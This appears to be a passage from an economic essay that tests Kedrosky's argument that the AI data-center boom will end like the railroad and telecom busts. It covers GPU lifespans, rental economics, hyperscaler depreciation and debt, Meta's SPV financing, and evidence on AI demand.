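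The railroad bust did more damage partly because the railroad boom was several times larger relative to the economy, and partly because of who bore the losses. Cooke had put depositors' money into a railroad, and when his bank closed, people had reason to worry about every other bank that had lent to railroads. In 2001 many of the losses fell on shareholders, who can't demand their money back. Telecom companies also owed a great deal, but pension funds, insurers and mutual funds held much of that debt, and their customers couldn't start a bank run. Deposit insurance protected ordinary bank depositors.

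Falling prices made the railroads' debts harder to repay. If freight rates drop by 30 percent, a railroad with the same traffic takes in 30 percent less but owes the same interest. After 2000, the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates and keep the general price level from falling. Cheap borrowing also helped housing and car sales, which offset some of the decline in business investment.

Kedrosky's history is therefore better evidence that investors will lose money than that a depression will follow. How far the losses spread depends on who has lent the money, whether those lenders can be forced to sell, and what the government does.

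### Did telecom starve manufacturers of capital?

Kedrosky told Krugman that the telecom boom drew money away from American manufacturers, leaving them "increasingly starved of capital." He offered no data for this, but if he is right, a boom can do harm even while it lasts.

If telecom had taken capital from manufacturers, as Kedrosky argues, manufacturers should have invested less during the boom and recovered after it. Instead, their capital spending rose until about 2000 and then fell along with telecom's. Manufacturing employment held at around 17 million through the late 1990s, then fell by about 3 million between 2000 and 2003, after the supposed competition for capital had ended. The economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott linked the losses to a 2000 law that removed the threat of sudden tariff increases on Chinese goods. The spending and employment figures are totals, so they don't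 rule out that some small manufacturers struggled to borrow.

Telecom didn't have to take capital from factories, because heavy foreign investment was adding to the supply of capital in the United States. But foreign investors had to buy dollars, which pushed up the dollar and may have hurt manufacturers by making American exports more expensive. Krugman compared Kedrosky's argument to "Dutch disease," the decline of Dutch manufacturing after the Netherlands discovered natural gas. That decline is usually attributed in large part to a rising currency, which fits the 1990s better than a shortage of loans does.

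### Perez's more favorable reading

The economist Carlota Perez drew a more hopeful lesson from the same history in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). In her account, investors speculate on a new technology, companies build more than customers can yet use, and the bubble bursts. A long period of deployment follows, as businesses learn what the technology is good for and growth spreads across the economy. Derek Thompson relied on this framework when he was sure that AI was a bubble. The technology analyst Ben Thompson uses it in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, where he writes that the AI bubble will almost certainly pop but that "bubbles have real benefits."

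The main benefit of speculative investment is that infrastructure gets built early. Nobody knows which uses of a new network will be profitable until the network exists, so a careful investor would wait for proof of demand. An article in FA Magazine (2025) argues that speculators pay for the infrastructure years before experiments turn up profitable uses, and adds that when the builders failed, "no one tore up the railroad tracks." Railroads did tear up a great deal of track, but decades later. The economic historian DeLong (2025) likewise expects AI's infrastructure and capabilities to persist even if many investors lose money. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note, concludes that telecom's fiber thesis of 2000 "turned out to be right."

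Perez and Kedrosky agree on a good deal. Kedrosky wrote in November 2026 that earlier build-outs had caused massive losses even though the assets were often useful in the long run. Perez focuses mainly on what society gains from a bubble, while Kedrosky focuses on the people who pay for it, and Global Crossing illustrates both. Perez's sequence is less persuasive as a defense of overbuilding. A slower build-out might have produced the same railroads with less waste, and Ahamed estimates that the 1873 crash set the network back by half a decade.

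Kedrosky objects when people use this history as reassurance. He told Krugman that "these things always work themselves out" is "faith based argumentation," and patronizing given the scale of the spending. He said companies like Oracle now borrow as much in a year as the government of a mid-sized European country.

Kedrosky is right that a good outcome after two or three earlier busts doesn't guarantee another. But his forecast of a crash relies on the same few cases. If the railroads and fiber are good evidence that AI will crash, they are also some evidence that people will find a use for what is left. To predict the crash but not the reuse, he needs a reason why this aftermath would differ. The short life of chips gives him one, and it is a stronger argument than his charge that expecting a good outcome is a matter of faith.

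### How often build-outs end in a bust

The broadest count available contradicts Kedrosky's claim that an AI boom without a crash would be a first. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) summarizes Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries, which found some 200 booms that required a physical build-out. About 50 of these booms did not end in a bust. The other three-quarters did, including those in British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s, and share prices in these busts fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak.

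Warren and Gildea do not specify in their summary how large a rise in investment counts as a boom or how bad an outcome counts as a bust. The 58 percent figure describes what happened in the busts and isn't a threshold for identifying them. Different definitions could change the count considerably. For example, American phone companies spent heavily on 5G networks around 2020, which may or may not count as a boom depending on the threshold. None of the large carriers went bankrupt afterwards, so a test based on defaults would not count 5G as a bust. But Verizon's share price roughly halved between late 2020 and the autumn of 2023, so a test based on share prices might.

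Kedrosky could reply that bicycles are the wrong comparison, because he is talking about infrastructure large enough to move the whole economy. That is fair, but it leaves him with the four build-outs on his list. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real results. Four crashes in four build-outs become five in six, or 83 percent. The rule treats the cases as independent and fairly chosen, which remembered bubbles are not, so 83 percent is probably too high, though it is close to Gildea's 75 percent. Both figures support calling a bust likely but not inevitable.

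Kedrosky's wording has since become more cautious. In his November 2026 post, he wrote that past build-outs "usually" attracted more capital than anyone could justify, which allows for exceptions.

Warren and Gildea find that AI shares two traits with the booms that went bust: investors can buy shares in companies devoted entirely to the technology, and outsiders are funding much of the construction, often with debt. But the earlier busts came after companies had built ahead of demand from paying customers, which Warren and Gildea estimate AI companies have not done so far.

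## Where the comparison breaks: chips, financing and demand

Kedrosky expects a worse aftermath this time because of his fourth premise, that AI equipment doesn't last nearly as long as track or fiber. He told Krugman that a data center full of GPUs is like "a warehouse full of bananas." If he is right, whoever buys a bankrupt data center will get far less for the money than the buyers of Global Crossing did.

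### The powered shell

Builders reply that even if the chips don't last, the "powered shell", a building with cooling equipment and a grid connection, will last and can house new chips. Kedrosky answers that chips are 60 to 70 percent of the cost. On a $10 billion site, an owner who keeps the entire shell must still spend $6 to $7 billion on new chips. Replacing $6.5 billion of chips costs about $1.1 billion a year if they last six years, and about $2.2 billion a year if they last three.

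The example leaves out that new chips do more work for the money. The accounting scholar Rajgopal (2026) defines replacement value in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* as the cost of buying the same amount of useful work today. If that cost has halved by the time the chips need replacing, $3.25 billion restores the site's original capacity, although the owner may have to spend more to keep up with rivals. But the shell can become outdated too. A traditional rack of servers often drew 5 to 10 kilowatts and a current AI rack draws well over 100, so many existing buildings can't take the new racks without extensive retrofits, according to Van Nieuwerburgh.

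Early iron rails also wore out quickly, often in less than ten years on busy lines, and railroads began replacing them with steel in the 1860s and 1870s. But rails were a much smaller part of a line's cost than chips are of a data center's, and the routes lasted, with their embankments, bridges and tunnels. A railroad that had to replace its rails therefore still owned most of what it had paid for.

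### How long GPUs run

Kedrosky told Krugman that chips usually fail from heat before they become obsolete. Training runs GPUs at full load day and night, while the load from answering users' requests rises and falls over the day. He compared a chip used for training to a car that has run two 24-hour races, and a chip used for answering requests to a car that has spent the same number of hours going to church on Sundays. He put the mean time between failures at about two and a half years, and said a data center with 10,000 or 20,000 GPUs should expect one to fail every three or four hours.

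Those figures don't agree. If 10,000 chips fail one every three hours, the average chip lasts 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years. If 20,000 chips fail one every four hours, the average chip lasts nine years.

The figure of three or four hours may come from Meta's training of its Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or once every 3.1 hours, according to figures reproduced by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. But the causes included software bugs and network cables. Meta attributed 148 of the stoppages to faulty GPUs and 72 to the memory attached to them. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) points out that most memory errors clear up after a restart, so even those 220 stoppages aren't a count of dead chips.

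Zeoli prefers to count the GPUs that operators physically replaced. On Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, that total was six, among 448 A100s (the H100's predecessor) over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The best evidence on Kedrosky's side comes from an older supercomputer, Titan at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A 2020 analysis found that its 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses that analysis to set its depreciation rate.

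| Chips | What the figure counts | Per 100 chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPUs, as Kedrosky describes them | failures | 40 |
| Titan, 2012–2019 | failures | about 36 |
| Llama 3.1 training run | stoppages due to GPUs or their memory | about 9 |
| Delta, H100s | cards replaced | 0.82 |
| Delta, A100s | cards replaced | 0.36 |

Titan's replacement GPUs lasted longer than the originals, which suggests that the first batch had a particular weakness. Heat also played a part. The software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that GPUs at the bottom of each cabinet, where cold air entered, survived longer than those higher up. But later machines have held up well under heavy use. The French supercomputer Jean Zay keeps its GPUs busy 85 to 94 percent of the time for five or six years and then moves them to lighter work, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source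 Large Language Model* (2026).

Two and a half years is therefore much too short as a general figure for recent chips. But the H100 record from Delta covers less than five months, so it can't rule out later wear, and the newest racks run at higher power than anything in the table.

Failures also cost money even when the chip survives, because a stopped machine does no work. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of errors on Delta, projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent more capacity than their workload requires. For a site with $6.5 billion of chips, that would mean spending another $325 million to $1.3 billion.

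### What an old GPU earns

A chip that still works can lose its owner money if rents fall. By Zeoli's figures, an H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, and one-year contracts had dropped to $1.70 by October 2025. Contracts had recovered to $2.35 by March 2026, and short-term rentals were $2.75 in September. The A100 started at $4.10 an hour in 2020 and now rents for $1.02 to $1.58, but it costs only about $0.40 an hour to run.

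Zeoli calculates what an H100 earns if its owner paid $40,000 for it in late 2023, including its share of the server and network, and rents it out 70 percent of the time. After running costs, it earns $32,500 in the first year and $17,800 in the second, so it recovers its price before the second year ends. Over six years it earns about $101,000, assuming rents hold at $2.35 an hour.

A later buyer would do much worse. Suppose someone pays the same $40,000 for a chip that initially rents for $2.35 an hour, and the rent then falls by 18 percent a year, Zeoli's figure for the A100. The chip earns about $12,000 in its first year and $2,900 in its sixth, for a total of about $41,000, which covers the purchase price but leaves almost nothing for interest or profit. Most of the boom's spending came after 2023, so this case is more relevant to Kedrosky's forecast than the early buyer's.

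*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) gives a more favorable estimate, that a data center with Nvidia's newer racks pays for itself in about a year. This is close to a best case because it uses the on-demand prices that cloud companies quoted in October 2025, and customers who sign long contracts usually pay less.

Resale prices look worse than rents. An A100 sold on eBay for about $1,900 in March 2026, 84 percent below its original price, and an older V100 for $60, according to *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which proposes building cheap clusters from discarded cards. But a working A100 rented out at the lowest rate above would earn about $3,800 a year after running costs, twice its resale price. The gap probably exists because the resale market is thin and because a buyer must also pay for a server, power and finding customers before a used card can earn anything.

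Hyperscalers assume longer hardware lives in their accounts than Kedrosky does. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all settled on six years for their servers by 2023 or 2024, up from three or four, according to SiliconANGLE. *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025) reports that Amazon went back to five years for some of its equipment in January 2025, citing the pace of technology development. The change added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation for the year, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta instead lengthened its estimate to 5.5 years, which Hudson Labs reports cut its depreciation by $2.29 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

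The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the useful lives these companies assume are unreasonable. Zeoli objects to spreading a chip's cost evenly over six years, rather than to the six-year life itself, because a chip earns most of its money early. A growing company has mostly young chips, so its profits look better than they will later. In his model, depreciation equals 31 percent of the cash generated by a fleet that grows by half each year, and 40 percent once growth stops. A halt in construction would therefore cut reported margins even if every chip performed as planned.

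The investment manager Brightman, quoted in Fortune (2026), says an asset is obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and cost of capital. He thinks AI hardware reaches that point well before five or six years. His test is right for the original investors, but someone who buys the chips cheaply after a bankruptcy needs only enough rent to cover running costs and the low price. On that basis, a six-year-old A100 is still worth running. A bust would leave working chips that provide several years of cheap computing, far less than the decades of use people got from track and fiber.

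### Borrowing against a rich tenant

Railroad and fiber companies were often new firms that borrowed heavily before they had earned much. Hyperscalers paid for the first years of the AI boom largely from their profits on advertising, software and online shopping. Kedrosky's argument about financing concerns how they have funded it since, especially through special-purpose vehicles (SPVs), separate companies that each own a single project and borrow against it.

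Van Nieuwerburgh describes the largest example, Meta's Hyperion campus, which cost about $30 billion:

1. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion.
2. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025, so debt covers about 90 percent of the cost. At the end of 2025, debt on Meta's own balance sheet was 25 percent by book value.
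3. Meta is the only tenant. It has agreed to five leases of four years each, starting in 2029, but can leave part or all of the campus whenever a lease ends.
4. If it leaves, Beignet sells the property, and Meta pays any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum. If the minimum were $20 billion and the campus sold for $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion.

Standard & Poor's rated the SPV's debt one notch below Meta's own. Kedrosky says lenders "look through" the SPV to Meta's credit and don't care what happens inside the building. In 1873 the Northern Pacific railroad had no tenant with credit like Meta's. Jay Cooke sold its bonds to the public by using 1,500 salespeople and paying 1,300 newspapers, according to Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business*.

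Meta's guarantee weakens Kedrosky's warning about short leases. The landlord in his warning depends on the tenant renewing after four years, whereas Beignet's lenders have a claim on Meta whether or not it renews. The arrangement keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet, but Meta pays an interest rate at least one percentage point higher than if it had borrowed directly, which adds more than $5 billion over the life of the bond.

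Kedrosky thinks these deals lead to overbuilding because the same financing structure can be reused for one project after another. Investors like the yield and the well-known tenant, so they fund the next project whether or not the last one has any use for its chips. He adds that some contracts require a tenant who cancels early to pay the present value of all the remaining rent. Lenders have told him they wouldn't mind a cancellation, because they could then lend the money again. He calls this an incentive to make bad loans, but a loan repaid early and in full is a good one for the lender. The tenant bears the loss, because it must pay even if it turns out not to need the building.

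### From profits to debt

The contrast with the indebted railroads was sharp in 2023 but has faded quickly. Hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and passed the 2025 figure in the first half of 2026, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* (2026). In Van Nieuwerburgh's September paper, the five companies' capex exceeds their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. Chang's *AI's payback math* (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capex, had already turned negative over the twelve months to June.

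Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's estimate that hyperscalers have promised $970 billion in lease payments, $660 billion of which does not appear as debt on their balance sheets. Still, he wrote in March 2026 that it would be premature to say AI infrastructure poses a systemic risk like that of past credit booms.

The borrowing is likely to grow. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom*, conclude that the planned investment is too large for companies to fund from operating cash flow, and that private credit will supply a fast-growing part of the debt. When Bank of America asked fund managers where a debt panic would most probably start, almost 40 percent chose hyperscalers' capex, according to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*

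Krugman (2026), in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, predicts that the build-out Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts won't happen, because two obstacles will force companies to postpone or cancel many of the projects. Lenders are losing confidence, as shown by the price of default insurance, which has soared since the summer for several AI companies, especially Oracle and the GPU rental company CoreWeave. The public is also hostile, and local governments are refusing permits. Krugman thinks this could be good for the economy, because the bubble might deflate instead of bursting.

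Slower construction would help companies that have already built, since fewer new chips would compete with theirs. But the crash of 1873 also began with lenders losing confidence. Whether a bubble deflates depends on which companies can carry on without new loans. Microsoft and Alphabet can cut their capital spending and rely on their other businesses, but Krugman says CoreWeave may well go bust.

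### Shortage and revenue

Most of the fiber laid in the 1990s went unused for years, but AI chips are scarce. By March 2026 customers had rented all the H100s available on demand, and CoreWeave reported rising prices even for A100s, according to Zeoli.

Revenue has surged too, which is why Derek Thompson gave up the view that AI is a bubble in early 2026. He had expected spending to grow faster than revenue could. Anthropic and OpenAI released new agents in late 2025, and within two months Anthropic's revenue doubled. OpenAI was reportedly adding $1 billion of annualized revenue every week.

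Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. To also cover the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue must grow by 64 percent a year. That growth would multiply revenue by 2.7 in two years, which implies that the yearly cost will rise to about 3.8 times today's. If revenue grew by 40 percent a year instead, it would cover only 73 percent of that cost. Companies can still cancel orders for chips that haven't been delivered, which would reduce the revenue they need.

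The estimate depends heavily on how long chips last. If chips make up three-quarters of the yearly cost and last four years rather than the assumed six, the estimate falls from 143 percent to 104 percent. That is still a better position than the fiber companies were in, because many customers are already paying.

### Kedrosky's doubts about demand

One of Kedrosky's replies is that demand comes mostly from software. He told Krugman in December 2025 that training took up about 60 percent of data centers' work and consumers' questions only 5 or 6 percent, while coding was a huge part of the rest. Most people will never write software, so he sees no obvious source for the next round of growth. In March he suggested to Thompson that revenue from coding agents might be a "sugar high" that fades once most software engineers use them.

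He also thinks circular deals exaggerate demand. Nvidia invests in a company on condition that it uses Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia's own money pays for some of its sales. Telecom equipment makers' loans to their customers had a similar effect, though Nvidia receives shares instead of making a loan. Hoarding also makes demand look larger, because companies that fear a power shortage reserve all the sites they can and decide later what to do with them.

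Rental prices are a partial check of demand. Nvidia's investments can inflate its own sales, but they don't directly explain why customers pay more to rent six-year-old A100s. Hoarding might explain it, since a company that fears a shortage will rent chips before it needs them. Rising rents show that customers want the chips, but they don't show whether those customers are earning money with them.

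Kedrosky also based his forecast of a slowdown on his view that models had almost stopped improving outside software. He expected companies to do less training as a result, and small, cheap models to take over more of the remaining work. The agents that Anthropic and OpenAI released in late 2025 are evidence against that view. According to Thompson, they can work through complex projects on their own, using several stages of reasoning. Such a project takes far more computing than a single question, so demand could keep growing even if companies did less training.

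Kedrosky's explanation of why AI models are good at writing software has held up better. A small mistake in a program usually breaks it, so a model in training gets a clear signal that its code is wrong. The signal is less clear for English, because two versions of a sentence may be equally good. Progress in software therefore doesn't guarantee equal progress in work that is harder to check, such as legal advice or management, where AI companies hope to find many of their next customers.

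Better models also don't guarantee profits. They give companies a reason to keep training and customers a reason to pay, but if several companies can offer nearly the same thing, competition pushes the price down toward the cost of running the chips. Kedrosky makes a related point about forecasts that AI will capture a tenth of the world's $35 trillion wage bill. If AI does a $100 job for $5, that part of the market shrinks to $5, so a share of the old total is a poor estimate of AI revenue.

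Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton CITP gives a reason to think hyperscalers will do better than the companies that built earlier infrastructure. Regulators eventually limited what railroads and electric utilities could charge. A railroad also couldn't see which farms were most profitable, and it would have struggled to run them itself. Hyperscalers face no such limits on their prices, can see from usage which applications are succeeding, and already sell software that competes with their customers' products. They might therefore keep much of the kind of value that railroads passed on to farmers, and earn enough to pay for the data centers.

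That requires pricing power, which free or cheap alternatives take away. Kshirsagar himself sees models that anyone can download and run as the main counterweight. Krugman thinks they are already having an effect. He says the most obvious reason the biggest spenders won't earn back their outlays is competition from cheaper Chinese models, which are less powerful but good enough for many businesses.
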